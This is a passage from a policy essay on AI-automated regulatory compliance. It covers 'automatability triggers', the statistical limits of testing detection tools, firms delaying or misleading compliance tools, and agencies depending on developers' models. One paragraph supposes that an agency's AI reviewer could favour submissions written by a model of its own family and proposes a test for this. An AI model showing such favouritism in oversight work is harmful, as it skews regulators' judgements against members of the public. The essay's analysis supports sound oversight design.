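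These methods work best together. A single agreed rater could produce cheap monthly readings, and a rival's model could identify the disputed records. People would then need to label samples only when a reading came near the threshold. The developer's rivals would need to learn only whether the pact had taken effect.

### Automated compliance

Public bodies could use AI to check whether developers obey the law, and developers could use it to show that they do. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, predict that AI systems will take over much of the work that regulation creates, such as testing models, monitoring for incidents, filing transparency reports and answering regulators' questions. Ohm (2025), in *Toward Compliance Zero*, also writes about the vanishing costs of compliance. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) argues that complying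 by hand will become unsustainable as AI systems grow larger and change faster.

O'Keefe and Frazier, who place themselves on opposite sides of the debate over regulating AI, propose that some laws take effect only when AI can do most of the compliance work cheaply, a condition they call an "automatability trigger". Their example, which uses illustrative numbers, is a law on exporting models that help untrained people engineer pathogens. It would take effect a month after the US Secretary of Commerce found a tool that could identify which models the law covers. The tool would have to wrongly flag no more than 1% of harmless models, miss no more than 1% of dangerous ones, cost at most $10,000 per model and be available to every firm on fair terms.

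To show with 95% confidence that a tool met the 1% limit on misses, a tester would need it to catch every one of about 300 models known to be dangerous. Fewer than 300 such models probably exist, so either the Secretary would have to rely on judgement or the law would never take effect. O'Keefe and Frazier concede that a dangerous capability could arrive before the tool, in which case the law would take effect too late.

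The trigger could also give regulated companies some control over when regulation begins. If only leading developers could build the tool, they could delay the law by not selling it or by charging more than the limit. O'Keefe and Frazier expect the promise of a market to encourage firms to build such tools. That seems right for an independent vendor, but a developer the law would restrict might gain more from delaying the law.

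They also suggest rewarding firms that properly use approved tools, for instance by inspecting them less often or presuming that they complied. Firms that misled the tool or gave it incomplete information would lose this protection, but a regulator could catch them only by finding the records they had left out. LawAI's *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?* says that regulated firms already often submit inaccurate or outdated data, and that many agencies lack the resources to act on it. An AI system could help an agency find contradictions in that data, but it couldn't supply records that a firm left out.

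O'Keefe and Frazier also see uses for AI in writing rules. A company's system could work out how a proposed rule would affect the company and write a response, and the agency's system could analyse all the responses. The agency could then draft and compare many more versions of a rule than its staff could alone. The agency's system could also answer a company's questions almost instantly, without showing human regulators what the company had disclosed unless a dispute made it relevant.

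If the company used a model from the same family as the agency's to write its submission, the agency's model could favour that submission over a letter from a member of the public because of the shared family. The agency could test for this by having models from several families write the same objection and checking whether its own model rates the versions differently.

### When regulators depend on the companies they regulate

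An agency that reviews Anthropic with Claude, or OpenAI with GPT, depends on the company it oversees much as an outside evaluator does, but for longer. An evaluator's investigation ends after a few weeks, while an agency builds its forms, thresholds and staff training around a tool. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest approving compliance tools only when several vendors qualify, mainly to keep prices competitive. That would also make it easier for an agency to switch vendors. Having several vendors helps less with bias if they are all developers under the same law, because they might all prefer a lenient reading of it.

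The US government has already had to plan for a sudden change of AI supplier. According to Tom's Hardware, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026 after the company refused to relax its limits on autonomous weapons. President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then outlined a six-month phase-out of Anthropic's tools across the government. An agency that had built its reviews around Claude would have had six months to choose another model, test it on labelled cases and reset its thresholds. It would also have had to re-rate old records to keep its figures comparable. A vendor can also cause this disruption by retiring a version or changing what its model refuses to do.

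The same dispute shows how closely officials can examine a person's ties to a developer. CAISI's previous director, Collin Burns, lost the job after four days. White House officials had been concerned about his connection to Anthropic, where he had worked, although he had given up his equity to join CAISI. A government that worries about a director's former employer has at least as much reason to ask who made the model it uses to analyze evidence.

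LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* argues that if a few AI systems could do nearly all of a department's work, their design would matter at least as much as who leads the department, so Congress might reasonably have a say in that design. Congressional involvement would be excessive for a model that sorts public comments, but it is easier to justify for one that decides which developers an agency inspects.

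Agencies can depend less on any one developer's model without building their own. They can keep a fixed copy of a model on their own machines and have a tested replacement ready from another developer. They can also require outside evaluators to disclose their tools. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that California passed SB 813 in September 2026. The law lets evaluators earn a state designation by showing expertise, independence and documented methods, though developers don't have to hire one. California could require the documented methods to cover any AI model the evaluator uses for analysis.

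Kalkar and colleagues also argue that a finding about an AI system should apply only to the version and use that the evaluator examined. The same limit makes sense for approval of a compliance tool. When the vendor changes the model inside the tool, the agency should retest it on labelled cases the vendor has never seen.
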